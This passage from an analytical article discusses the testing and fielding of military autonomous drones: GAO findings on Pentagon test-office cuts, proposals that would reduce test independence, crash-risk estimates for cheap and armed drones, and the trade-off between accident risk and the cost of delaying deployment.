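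In a June 2026 report, the GAO warned that these cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The test office's remaining staff told GAO auditors that they were covering unfamiliar subjects and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap is especially worrying for autonomous vehicles, which can fail far more often under jamming than in ordinary tests. The test office also closed its directorate for policy and emerging technologies, which may delay test procedures for reinforcement learning.

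The GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Even a full-sized test office could not have measured a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours. The office is useful mainly because it can insist on realistic conditions and challenge a developer's conclusions without having a stake in the sale.

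Other proposed changes could reduce that independence further. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a robotics command with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the organisation that wanted the drones would also help judge them. Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort to adopt autonomous systems faster, will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which to expand (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Combat performance is excellent evidence of whether a drone is useful, but it reveals little about rare accidents unless somebody also records the wrong targets and lost vehicles.

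### Expendable vehicles and the cost of waiting

People often argue that cheap drones with nobody aboard can be allowed to fail more often than crewed aircraft, which is sound when only the drone is lost. On the severity grid, losing a $50,000 drone in an empty field is negligible, and an army may do better with a hundred imperfect drones than with ten reliable ones. But the harm a falling drone does to people on the ground depends little on its price.

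A small unarmed drone might have a lethal area of 5 square metres and crash once in 100 hours. Over land with 10 people per square kilometre, it would cause about half as many expected deaths per hour as the larger drone in the earlier example, although it crashes 100 times as often. If it carried a warhead that exploded in every crash and killed everyone within 15 metres, it would cause about 70 times as many expected deaths per hour as the larger drone. A fuse that arms only near the target would remove most of this extra danger. On a cheap attack drone, such a fuse may be a better investment than a more reliable autopilot.

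Friendly troops are often the most exposed to accidents. Thirty soldiers in a 100-metre by 100-metre area are as densely packed as a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, and drones may take off and land beside them. A cheap drone can also bring down an expensive crewed helicopter by flying into it. Accidents can have diplomatic consequences too. Senator Gallego asks whether an enemy might deliberately cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons so that allies withdraw US basing and overflight rights.

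Delay can also lead to deaths if the vehicle would have protected people. A Pentagon memo of September 2026 on counter-drone systems tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). That is reasonable, since refusing a working defence leaves people exposed to attack drones. The memo also requires a signed explanation for every refusal and allows interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. An official under pressure may wrongly treat a short test without failures as proof of low risk.

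The case for fielding a combat drone early depends partly on how likely war is and whether the drone would work in one. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, if fielding it a year early would cause one extra accidental death but save 50 aircrew in a war that year, early fielding would save lives on average when the chance of war is above 2 per cent. The figure of 50 is especially doubtful because it assumes that the drones will work against an enemy who is trying to make them fail. If there were an even chance that one form of jamming would disable the whole fleet, the threshold would double to 4 per cent.

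An air force can reduce the conflict by deciding separately whether to build drones and how to use them. It can start production now, keep peacetime flights over sparsely populated land, and let commanders accept more risk if a war begins. But peacetime flights on quiet routes will provide little evidence of how the drones perform in crowded airspace or under heavy jamming, so a commander who sends them into either would still rely mostly on simulations and short trials.
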